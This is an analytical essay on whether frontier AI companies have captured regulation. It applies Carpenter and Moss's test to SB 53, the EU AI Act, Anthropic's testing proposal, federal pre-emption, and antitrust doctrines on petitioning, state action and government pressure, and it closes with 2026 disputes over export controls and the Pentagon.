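Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the regulated industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. They set a demanding test for anyone who alleges capture, who should first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. The next step is to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The last is to show that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that change.

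A company's benefiting from a rule isn't enough to show regulatory capture, since almost every rule makes somebody richer. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large American firms had stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that laws also survive because of inertia or public support.

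Evidence of intent isn't enough to prove capture either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter proves only that one interested lawyer expected the commission to be useful to the railways, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that the railways had captured the commission.

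The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. In ProMarket, a publication about competition and regulation, Carpenter suggests defining it by the purposes written into statutes that Congress has passed and courts have upheld. This works well when an agency ignores its instructions, but badly if companies shaped the statute itself, as Stigler thought they had with laws on trucks.

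Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the rule than with no rule, and strong if it would be better to abolish or replace the rule. Companies can also capture policy by having rules weakened or removed, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. That would raise profits but usually wouldn't keep newcomers out, so it could be happening without explaining why so few companies build frontier AI.

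### What is known about influence on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for capture in American AI policy through 17 anonymous interviews with experts in January and February 2024. Most worked in universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staffers. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13.

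Most of them did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak regulation, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition, and two of those doubted that companies were seeking barriers to entry. One said developers had not yet succeeded commercially, so they had little to protect. That reason is out of date, now that Anthropic and OpenAI both earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with billion-dollar training runs, which is still consistent with the worked example.

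The interviews identify methods of influence better than they measure them. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly for convenience and contacted nobody who was working at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. The counts show what the experts considered important, and the table may have prompted some answers. Lobbying figures measure activity, but they don't show what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it. The number of Washington lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them.

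*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. However, large companies have often exploited existing rules.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct signs of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape how people talk about AI and attempts to evade or reinterpret existing laws. Their concept is much wider than Carpenter and Moss's because it includes cases such as a company breaking a copyright law, which does not change the law. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

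Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Public comments alone therefore don't seem to give companies control over the evidence that officials see, though they might if companies supplied so much technical material that officials came to depend on it. Companies may have more influence in private meetings, which the comments don't cover.

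### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has most of the features of ordinary regulation. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. The legislature's stated reasons included avoiding a burden on smaller companies behind the frontier.

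The procedure was less open towards the end. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for a September 11 hearing, covered amendments dated only six days earlier and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The same analysis lists changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at an annual run rate of $65 billion.

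This is unusually good evidence that industry opposition changed a policy. Several trade groups opposed the bill or demanded amendments, and Government Technology lists Meta and OpenAI among its most vocal opponents. The changes may not all have gone against the public interest, since raising the threshold served the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies. But without audits, the public has to rely more on what developers report about themselves, and the largest developers could easily afford the lower penalty. At most this looks like weak, corrosive capture, because the law still requires disclosures that were previously voluntary.

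SB 53 would make a poor barrier to entry. It largely requires what the legislature said major developers were already doing, though not all of them consistently. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want rules that copy their existing practices, so that competitors have to match them. Such rules could have appealed to Anthropic, which supported the bill. But according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the stricter duties apply only to the largest developers, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so any rivals the law burdened were mostly large companies too. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic backed the bill only days before it passed, after legislators had removed the audits.

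### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more likely to favour large companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act has no revenue threshold for these duties, so a small company that trained such a model would have much the same obligations as Google.

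The maximum fine is also a larger share of turnover for small companies. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 15 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million, but only 3 percent for any company with more than €500 million. The Commission may impose less. It gained these powers only in August 2026, so they cannot explain why the field was already small in 2025.

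Companies tried to weaken the Act. An EU researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies had sought to raise the computing threshold and widen an exemption for open-source models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs with a stake in the developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. This is good evidence of action and intent, but Mistral was a challenger, so an exemption might have made the market less concentrated while making the Act less protective. Birhane and colleagues add that a code of practice under the Act became weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights were optional. Industry helped draft the code, but that alone doesn't show which changes companies caused.

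If the Commission used its new powers to investigate leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that would be some evidence that these companies had not completely captured it. Opening an investigation would not show that either company had broken the law.

It would also reveal little about why the field is small, and might even help the two companies' competitors. The Commission would raise a different concern if it investigated American developers but ignored similar conduct by a European one, because it would be applying a general rule selectively.

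### Mandatory testing and the accusation against Anthropic

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed much stronger regulation. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Anthropic promised substantial money to support its draft law, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

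Miller argued in the Washington Examiner that only rich companies could afford independent tests, and that a ten-person start-up could not comply with complex rules. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture. Sacks compared the proposed regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many states. He predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China.

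Amodei replied in August that Anthropic had tried to propose rules that would slow frontier developers while helping smaller competitors. He cited the thresholds in California's bills and said that Anthropic wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for models behind the frontier. He exaggerated when he wrote that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue threshold. A company with less revenue that trains a large enough model must still report serious incidents and publish a short report with each release. But those duties are light, and the published report mostly covers basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses.

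Thresholds are a good answer to Miller's example, since a ten-person start-up is unlikely to train a model anywhere near the frontier. They are less help to a company about to catch up with Anthropic. It would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and waiting for approval might hurt it more than the tests would.

A fixed computing threshold would also reach smaller companies as chips improved. If a training run at the threshold costs $100 million today and the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, the same run will cost about $17 million in five years. California's law requires officials to recommend each year whether to update its definitions, and a federal testing law would need a similar review.

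Open-weight models are a harder case. Once people have downloaded a model, no government can fully reverse its release, so a regulator might reasonably want stronger evidence of safety beforehand. Requiring that evidence would burden open-weight developers more than Anthropic, which can withdraw its models. The extra burden would suggest capture only if it were larger than the difference in risk could justify.

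Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the danger to competition, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive regulation. But opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier AI company. Amodei's own comparison with aircraft is closer but less reassuring, because Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. Development costs probably explain most of that concentration, though safety certification adds to those costs.

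By Carpenter and Moss's test, Anthropic has clearly acted to influence policy. But the proposal was not yet law, so this was at most attempted capture. The main evidence of intent is that Anthropic might profit. Carpenter and Moss warn against inferring intent from motive alone, quoting the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Some of Anthropic's critics also have a financial motive, since investors in start-ups may profit from lighter rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture for this reason.

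As with the antitrust exemption, the terms Anthropic would accept could provide more evidence. For example, the government could pay to test newcomers' models, or test those models first. Either measure would reduce the protection for established developers without making the tests less strict. If Anthropic opposed both, the accusation of regulatory capture would become more plausible.

Miller also counts Anthropic's support for chip export controls as part of its strategy. But the government imposed the first of these controls in 2022, before Anthropic had released a chatbot, so the company's lobbying probably didn't cause them. Linking its lobbying to later restrictions would take separate evidence. Export controls also hurt Anthropic when they forced it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

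### Could deregulation be capture too?

Companies that oppose regulation can also be trying to capture policy. One way is through federal pre-emption, in which national rules override state ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of how pre-emption can weaken regulation.

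AI companies have supported pre-emption too. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry had still wanted to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal approach to replace it. He competes with many of those companies, so his account isn't neutral. Birhane and colleagues report that Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. They also report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg formed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

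Pre-emption can serve the public interest. If fifty states each had a rule that cost $100,000 a year to follow, a company operating in all of them would pay $5 million a year, a burden that would be heaviest for small companies. A single federal rule could provide the same protection for much less. Pre-emption without a replacement also saves companies that money, but it removes the protection, so it needs a stronger justification.

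Political donations show that companies tried to influence policy, but an administration that already disliked regulation might have issued the same order without them. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when it has clear democratic approval. Approval for the order was mixed, since voters had elected Trump, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Drafts that companies supplied to officials, or promises of money in return for the order, would be much stronger evidence of capture than donations.

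Even then, removing state rules would do little to explain why there are so few frontier developers, because it also lowers costs for newcomers. Deregulation is more likely to concentrate the field when it removes a check on the leaders. If companies persuaded officials to stop enforcing merger law, for instance, the largest developers could buy their closest rivals.

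## When governments take part: petition, compulsion, pressure and endorsement

American antitrust law allows companies to ask for policies that favour them. If the largest developers persuaded officials to stop enforcing merger law, this would mostly not count as collusion under antitrust law, though many people would call it collusion between companies and government. Officials who grant such policies may break other laws, such as those against bribery, but seldom antitrust law. The legal risk for companies comes from agreements among themselves that no law required.

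Companies and governments deal with one another in at least five ways:

| What happens | Who decides | Usual record | Does antitrust law apply to the companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies ask for a policy | The government | Letters, testimony and lobbying reports, but often nothing for a phone call | Not to the request |
| Government gives a legal order | The government | A statute, regulation or written order, usually public | Not to obeying it |
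| Government presses companies without an order | Each company, at least formally | Messages, call logs and leaks | Yes |
| Government approves the companies' own plan | The companies, then officials | A formal approval if a statute provides for one | Yes, unless a statute protects them |
| Government buys from a company or invests in it | Both sides | Contracts, award notices and share filings | Yes |

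These kinds of government involvement can follow one another quickly. Developers might ask Congress for a mandatory pause, fail to get it, and then pause together because a friendly official urged them to. The legal protection for their request to Congress would not cover the joint pause.

### How far petitioning immunity reaches

Around 1950, railways in the eastern United States paid for a publicity campaign against long-distance trucking and disguised it as the work of independent citizens' groups. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act. In *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled for the railways, holding that rivals may jointly seek laws that hurt their competitors, whatever their motives. *Pennington* (1965) confirmed that this protection also covers lobbying executive officials. Under this petitioning immunity, five developers could campaign together for a licensing law that kept out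 a sixth. If Congress passed the law, the sixth could not recover damages from the five for its effects.

The main exception is for sham petitions, which a company uses to hurt a competitor through the process rather than the government's decision. A developer might file fifty hopeless objections to a rival's data centre, expecting to lose them all but delay construction by a year. The US Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993) made this exception hard to use against a lawsuit. Film studios had sued a resort for renting videodiscs to its guests and lost, and the resort argued that their suit was a sham. The Court held that a sham suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, and that motive matters only if the suit meets this test. An email in which a developer hoped that a safety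 rule would ruin its competitors could help to prove regulatory capture, but it would therefore not remove the developer's immunity.

Companies also lose the protection if they restrain trade themselves to get a law passed. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court later ruled that this boycott was per se illegal, although the lawyers were trying to change public policy. Developers that jointly withheld new models until Congress regulated AI would be in a similar position.

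The immunity also does not reliably cover efforts to influence private bodies that write standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private association's meeting with 230 new members to vote down plastic conduit. Many states routinely copied the association's code into law, but the Court still refused immunity because the association was not a legislature and many of its members had a financial interest in the outcome.

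Private lobbying is as well protected as a public campaign and leaves much less evidence. On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary process for government review of frontier models before release. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning to tell him that some industry figures worried voluntary review could turn into licensing. Semafor reported that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were among those who persuaded the White House to stop, but that OpenAI supported the order. Leading developers were therefore lobbying against one another, which is hard to reconcile with a common plan to shape federal regulation, at least on this question.

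### When a state shields a private restraint

In 1940 California limited how many raisins its growers could sell, to raise the price. If the growers had agreed to this among themselves, they would have been running a cartel. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the programme because the state had commanded it, and Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain states. Lawyers call this exemption state-action immunity.

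But a state can't simply give private companies permission to collude. California also required wine producers to file resale prices and penalized wholesalers that charged less, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable. The Court rejected this scheme in *Midcal* (1980), holding that private companies can rely on the state's immunity only if the state has clearly stated a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out.

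Even a state agency may need supervision if competitors run it. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, and the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state had not supervised this conduct. According to the legal research service Midpage, an official who is not active in the market must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. The possibility of a review isn't enough. If California let a board of developers' employees order pauses, the developers would need an independent official to examine each pause in order to be immune.

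The state's own acts are much safer from challenge. In Columbia, South Carolina, the dominant billboard company had close ties to city officials, who restricted new billboards soon after a competitor arrived. A jury found that the company and the officials had conspired. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law has no exception for such conspiracies, partly because almost every regulation benefits someone who asked for it. An arrangement between officials and a favoured developer could therefore concentrate a market without anyone breaking antitrust law.

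*Parker* protects states, not companies that act with federal encouragement. Those companies are protected only if Congress has passed a statute that expressly or by clear implication protects them.

### A legal duty to stop

Suppose Congress banned all training runs above 10²⁷ operations until a public agency had approved the developers' safeguards. Five developers would stop on the same day, at great cost, each to avoid a penalty and whether or not it expected its rivals to obey. A plaintiff who knew nothing of the law might mistake this for strong evidence of a conspiracy. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), a challenge to rent control, where it held that landlords who charged no more than the legal maximum had not agreed on a rent, because the city had imposed the limit on them.

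The developers could also have lobbied for the ban together, since petitioning immunity would cover that. The agency would enforce the ban, so they would not need private inspections or penalties, which could otherwise serve as evidence of an agreement.

A conspiracy claim could still succeed over anything the law did not require. If the ban lasted 60 days and all five developers agreed to wait 90, they would have to justify the last 30 days like any other agreement. The wording of the law also matters, because a law that let a majority of developers decide when everyone must stop would leave that decision to competitors, much as California had left wine prices to producers.

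EU law draws a similar line. In *Ladbroke* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies escape liability if national law requires the conduct or leaves them no room to compete, but not if it encourages the conduct or makes it easier. A regulator's approval is not enough either. In 2010, the Court upheld a fine against Deutsche Telekom even though Germany's telecoms regulator had approved its charges, because the company could still have changed its retail prices enough to give competitors a fair chance.

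A member state's order may protect companies from EU competition rules only temporarily. Italian law once required match producers to divide output through a consortium. In *CIF* (2003), the EU Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must refuse to apply such a law if it conflicts with EU competition rules. The authority could not penalize the producers for obeying the law before then, but they could no longer rely on the law once the authority's decision became final. A member state that ordered its own AI developers to share out chips or customers might therefore protect them only until a similar decision became final.

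### Officials who look the other way

In the 1930s, large American oil companies bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to stop it from pushing prices down. When the government prosecuted them, they replied that federal officials had known about the purchases and welcomed them. A recovery law had allowed some industry agreements, but only with formal approval, which the companies had never obtained for this programme. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials who "winked at" the programme or tacitly approved it could not give the companies immunity, because Congress had specified how to get permission.

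Under this rule, three AI developers would gain no legal protection if a senior official told them over dinner that a joint delay would be good for the country. The president's praise for the September 2026 accord on audits wouldn't protect signatories that also used their meetings to agree on release dates. An official's encouragement might explain why the companies acted and might make a later prosecution embarrassing, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

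A government request could also make an agreement harder to infer. If an official separately asks each developer to wait two weeks, each may comply to stay on good terms with the government, regardless of what the others do. If the official tells each one that the others will wait only if it does, the official starts to resemble the cinema manager in *Interstate Circuit*. The messages each developer received would be better evidence of whether they agreed than the fact that they all waited.

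### Defense Production Act agreements

Federal law provides a formal way to approve some cooperation between rivals. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president or a delegate invite companies to make voluntary agreements that help meet defence needs. In June 2026, Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi said such agreements let munitions suppliers work together and "essentially collude" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

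The process is stricter than his phrase suggests. Before an agreement can take effect, the Justice Department must find that the agreement's purpose can't reasonably be achieved by one that harms competition less, or by no agreement at all, according to a notice about nuclear fuel in the Federal Register (2026). The Justice Department (2026) describes the resulting protection as a limited antitrust defence for actions taken to develop or carry out the approved agreement, and says that it, the FTC and the Energy Department will monitor the nuclear companies. Companies lose the defence if they go beyond the agreement or use it to violate antitrust law.

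Frontier developers might use section 708 to share warnings about AI systems that attack power grids or military networks, because such attacks are clearly a defence matter. Officials would find it harder to approve a general slowdown, since they would have to explain why defence required less capable American models and why separate safety rules for each developer would not work. The process also depends on officials wanting an agreement, and Ferguson, whose agency would help supervise it, has publicly expressed distrust of requests for antitrust protection.

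The Act's compulsory powers need regular renewal. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress most recently extended the Act through September 2026. Section 708 is exempt from the expiry clause, so voluntary agreements under it don't depend on that deadline.

### Four carmakers and California

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California's Air Resources Board to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars nationwide by 3.7 percent a year for model years 2022 to 2026. That comes to about 17 percent in total, before credits for electric and other advanced vehicles. The Obama administration had set somewhat stricter standards, and the Trump administration had proposed freezing them at their 2020 level.

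In August 2019 the Justice Department's antitrust division asked the four companies about the deal. The inquiry was legally reasonable because four competitors had accepted the same limit at the same time, and cleaner cars can cost more. If the companies had promised one another to meet the limit, California's approval would not necessarily have protected them. The framework was voluntary, so they could not argue that the state had ordered them to join. They would have had to show that their agreement carried out a clearly stated state policy under the state's active supervision, or that it didn't restrain trade unreasonably.

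But each company could also have had its own reason to accept. California can set its own emissions standards with federal permission, and other states may copy them. A carmaker that expected California to win its dispute with Washington might have preferred one predictable national limit to two sets of rules. Minutes of a meeting at which BMW agreed to sign only if Ford did would have suggested a conspiracy, while separate forecasts in which each company expected to save money whatever the others did would have suggested that they decided independently.

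The California framework's terms also made it less suspicious than the German carmakers' cooperation on AdBlue tanks, because they set a minimum that any participant could exceed and did not cover prices or designs.

The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. It published no finding that the deal was lawful, so the case is weak guidance for anyone planning something similar. In August 2020 the four companies and Volvo signed separate binding agreements with California, which made it clearer that each company's promise was to the state.

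The investigation may have been a form of government pressure. John Elias, a career lawyer in the division, testified to Congress in June 2020 that its leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump criticized the deal on Twitter. Makan Delrahim, who led the division, denied that politics had influenced it. The timing supports Elias's account, though the department might have examined a public agreement between four competitors anyway. In either case, one government had endorsed the deal while another was investigating it, so it would have been only partly true to say that "the government" approved it.

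### The White House commitments of 2023

On May 4, 2023, Biden administration officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not invite Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. An official explained that the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space", according to Fortune (2023). Such selective invitations could be the start of favoured treatment, since the invited companies learn early what officials want and can shape the plans.

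In July, Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection joined the original four in announcing voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies followed in September, including Nvidia and the smaller developers Cohere and Stability AI. The companies promised, among other things, to test new models before release, protect the trained parameters from theft, share information about risks and help people recognize AI-generated material.

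All fifteen companies made public promises on the same subjects, so a plaintiff would have had little trouble showing that they had cooperated, but much more trouble showing that they had restrained trade. The commitments did not set prices, divide customers or limit how quickly anyone could develop a model. Sharing information about risks could have been a problem if companies had also exchanged release dates, but the published text did not call for that. The government's endorsement would not have excused such an exchange.

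The commitments also do not explain why there were so few frontier developers. They gave participants no exclusive rights, and a newcomer could ignore them or make the same promises. They would have looked more like a barrier to entry if officials had later made chips or contracts available only to companies that had signed.

### Andreessen's account

In November 2024, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Biden officials had said in meetings that spring that AI would be "two or three companies" under government control. By his account, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, the officials told him not to start AI companies because they would not allow those companies to succeed.

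If Andreessen's account is accurate, it is direct evidence that some officials intended to keep the field small. He was there and described specific statements. But he didn't name the officials, has published no notes or recording, and had opposed AI regulation since at least June 2023. His firm had invested in xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, so rules that favoured a few established developers could have cost it money. That gave him reason both to be alarmed by such remarks and to exaggerate them.

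His partner, Ben Horowitz, had earlier given a milder account of the administration's views. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes him as saying that officials thought "only a few companies will be able to field big models". This could have been an ordinary prediction about training costs, which many economists shared. Officials who expected concentration might have planned to regulate those few companies without planning to stop others from competing. A listener who already distrusted the officials could easily have heard the prediction as a threat.

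The administration's public position also differed from the plan Andreessen described. Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. In July 2024, a few months after the alleged meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models at that time. Officials who wanted only two or three controllable companies would have had good reason to restrict models that anyone can download. These documents don't disprove Andreessen's account, since officials can say something different in private, but they state the government's considered position and are evidence against it. OpenAI would have been an obvious beneficiary of the alleged plan, but Altman also disputed the account, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*.

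Nothing that happened afterwards clearly matches the plan. The administration introduced no licence for AI companies, and xAI reached the top three in 2024. Biden left office in January 2025, so officials might have run out of time. A draft licensing rule or an instruction to a chip supplier would show that they had tried. Later endorsements of the account add little evidence unless they come from someone who attended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet, repeated the account in March 2026 during a dispute over Anthropic, but relied on what Andreessen had said in 2024.

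By then his own firm had become an insider. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported in February that senior White House officials regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government when considering policies that could affect AI companies.

### Model tests, requests and orders

Government institutes have tested frontier models under agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in the United States in August 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would also give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A developer that signs such an agreement makes a promise to the government, not to its competitors. If several developers then release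 models later than planned, the tests may explain the delay.

The tests can still affect competition. The cancelled order of May 2026 would have allowed a review of up to 90 days. If a developer leads the best open-weight models by four months, a 90-day wait uses up about three quarters of its lead over any rival that skips the review. A slow review could also favour whoever is first in the queue. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that developers had recently released six models in three months, and doubt the centre could have handled them all.

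Frazier and Rozenshtein also point out that officials would have helped to choose "trusted partners" for early access, on the basis of classified tests. This would have let officials favour particular companies for reasons the public could not check. Frazier and Rozenshtein still supported the order, partly because the alternative was access through private channels on terms that officials set case by case.

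Three weeks later the government intervened much more forcefully. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national, and Anthropic disabled both models on June 12. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

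It is less clear whether the government compelled OpenAI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI may have had little practical choice, having seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, said it was now clear that the government's vetting of models was "not voluntary at all".

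The difference between an order and a request still matters in antitrust law. Anthropic could show that the law had required it to withdraw its models, while OpenAI would have had to argue that it made its own decision in response to the government. That would be a good defence against a claim that it conspired with Anthropic, but only because nothing suggests that the two companies had promised each other anything. If they had, the government's request would not have protected them.

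An unpublished order also makes the cause of a slowdown harder to identify. Someone who saw only that two rivals had restricted their newest models in the same month might suspect an agreement. Just Security could examine the directive only through Anthropic's description, so a competitor or customer could not easily check whether Anthropic had done more than the directive required.

### Contracts and public shareholdings

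A government can favour a company by buying from it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award with the same ceiling. Anthropic's contract averages at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of the $65 billion revenue run rate it reportedly reached a year later. Contracts this small can't explain how the leading developers pay for training, and awards to four competing suppliers are poor evidence of a plan to favour one.

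The indirect benefits may be larger. Anthropic obtained a security clearance for secret work only after 18 months of vetting, so a new developer might have to wait much longer for its first classified contract than for its first commercial customer. This is a barrier to entry in one part of the market, even if officials apply the same checks to everyone. Waiving the checks for one developer, or writing contract requirements that only one could meet, would be stronger evidence of favouritism. Suppliers that agree among themselves who will win a contract are rigging bids, which is illegal per se even when the customer is the government.

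Shareholdings give the government a more direct interest in a company's profits. Suppose it owned 10 percent of a developer worth $500 billion. A rule that kept out newcomers and made the developer worth 4 percent more would increase the value of the government's stake by $2 billion. Officials who write such a rule may sincerely believe in it, but they would also be regulating a company that their government partly owns.

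The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The stake could give the government a reason to favour Intel over other chipmakers, but it does little to explain why there are so few frontier developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, is more relevant because it has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. As with private investors in rival companies, the useful evidence would be MGX's voting rights and its contacts with the two companies' managers.

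### Is "the government" one body?

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, involved most of these relations at once. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave the company a deadline of February 27, 2026. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) describes what followed, and Reuters and other sources report the later rulings.

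| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth | Threatened to exclude Anthropic as a security risk, or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act |
| February 27 | Trump | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products |
| February 27 | Hegseth | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic |
| March 4 | A senior Pentagon official | Wrote to Amodei about a contract that "we are very close here" |
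| April | National Security Agency and NASA | Reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model |
| August 27 | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco | Ruled the measures against Anthropic largely unlawful |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law |

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Judge Lin took this as a sign that the government did not actually fear sabotage, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim by two votes to one, and thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.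 In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

Losing the contract would not by itself have shown favouritism, because Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Lin accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. The order to contractors went much further. Amazon and Google both work for the military and rent computing capacity to Anthropic. If they had obeyed Hegseth's announcement literally, he could have cut a leading developer off from its chips without making any rule about AI.

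Lin blocked that order. Nothing indicates that Amazon and Google agreed with each other to stop serving Anthropic. If they had, *Socony-Vacuum* suggests that Hegseth's encouragement alone would not have protected them. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but its reported revenue kept growing quickly, so the government had evidently not shut it out of the wider market.

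The dispute is strong evidence against the idea that the US government protects all the leading developers. It is weaker evidence against the government protecting a particular one, since officials could punish Anthropic while favouring a competitor. Amodei suggested as much in an internal memo, where he attributed Anthropic's treatment partly to its not having supported Trump. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and OpenAI may have got a deal simply because it was willing to accept one.

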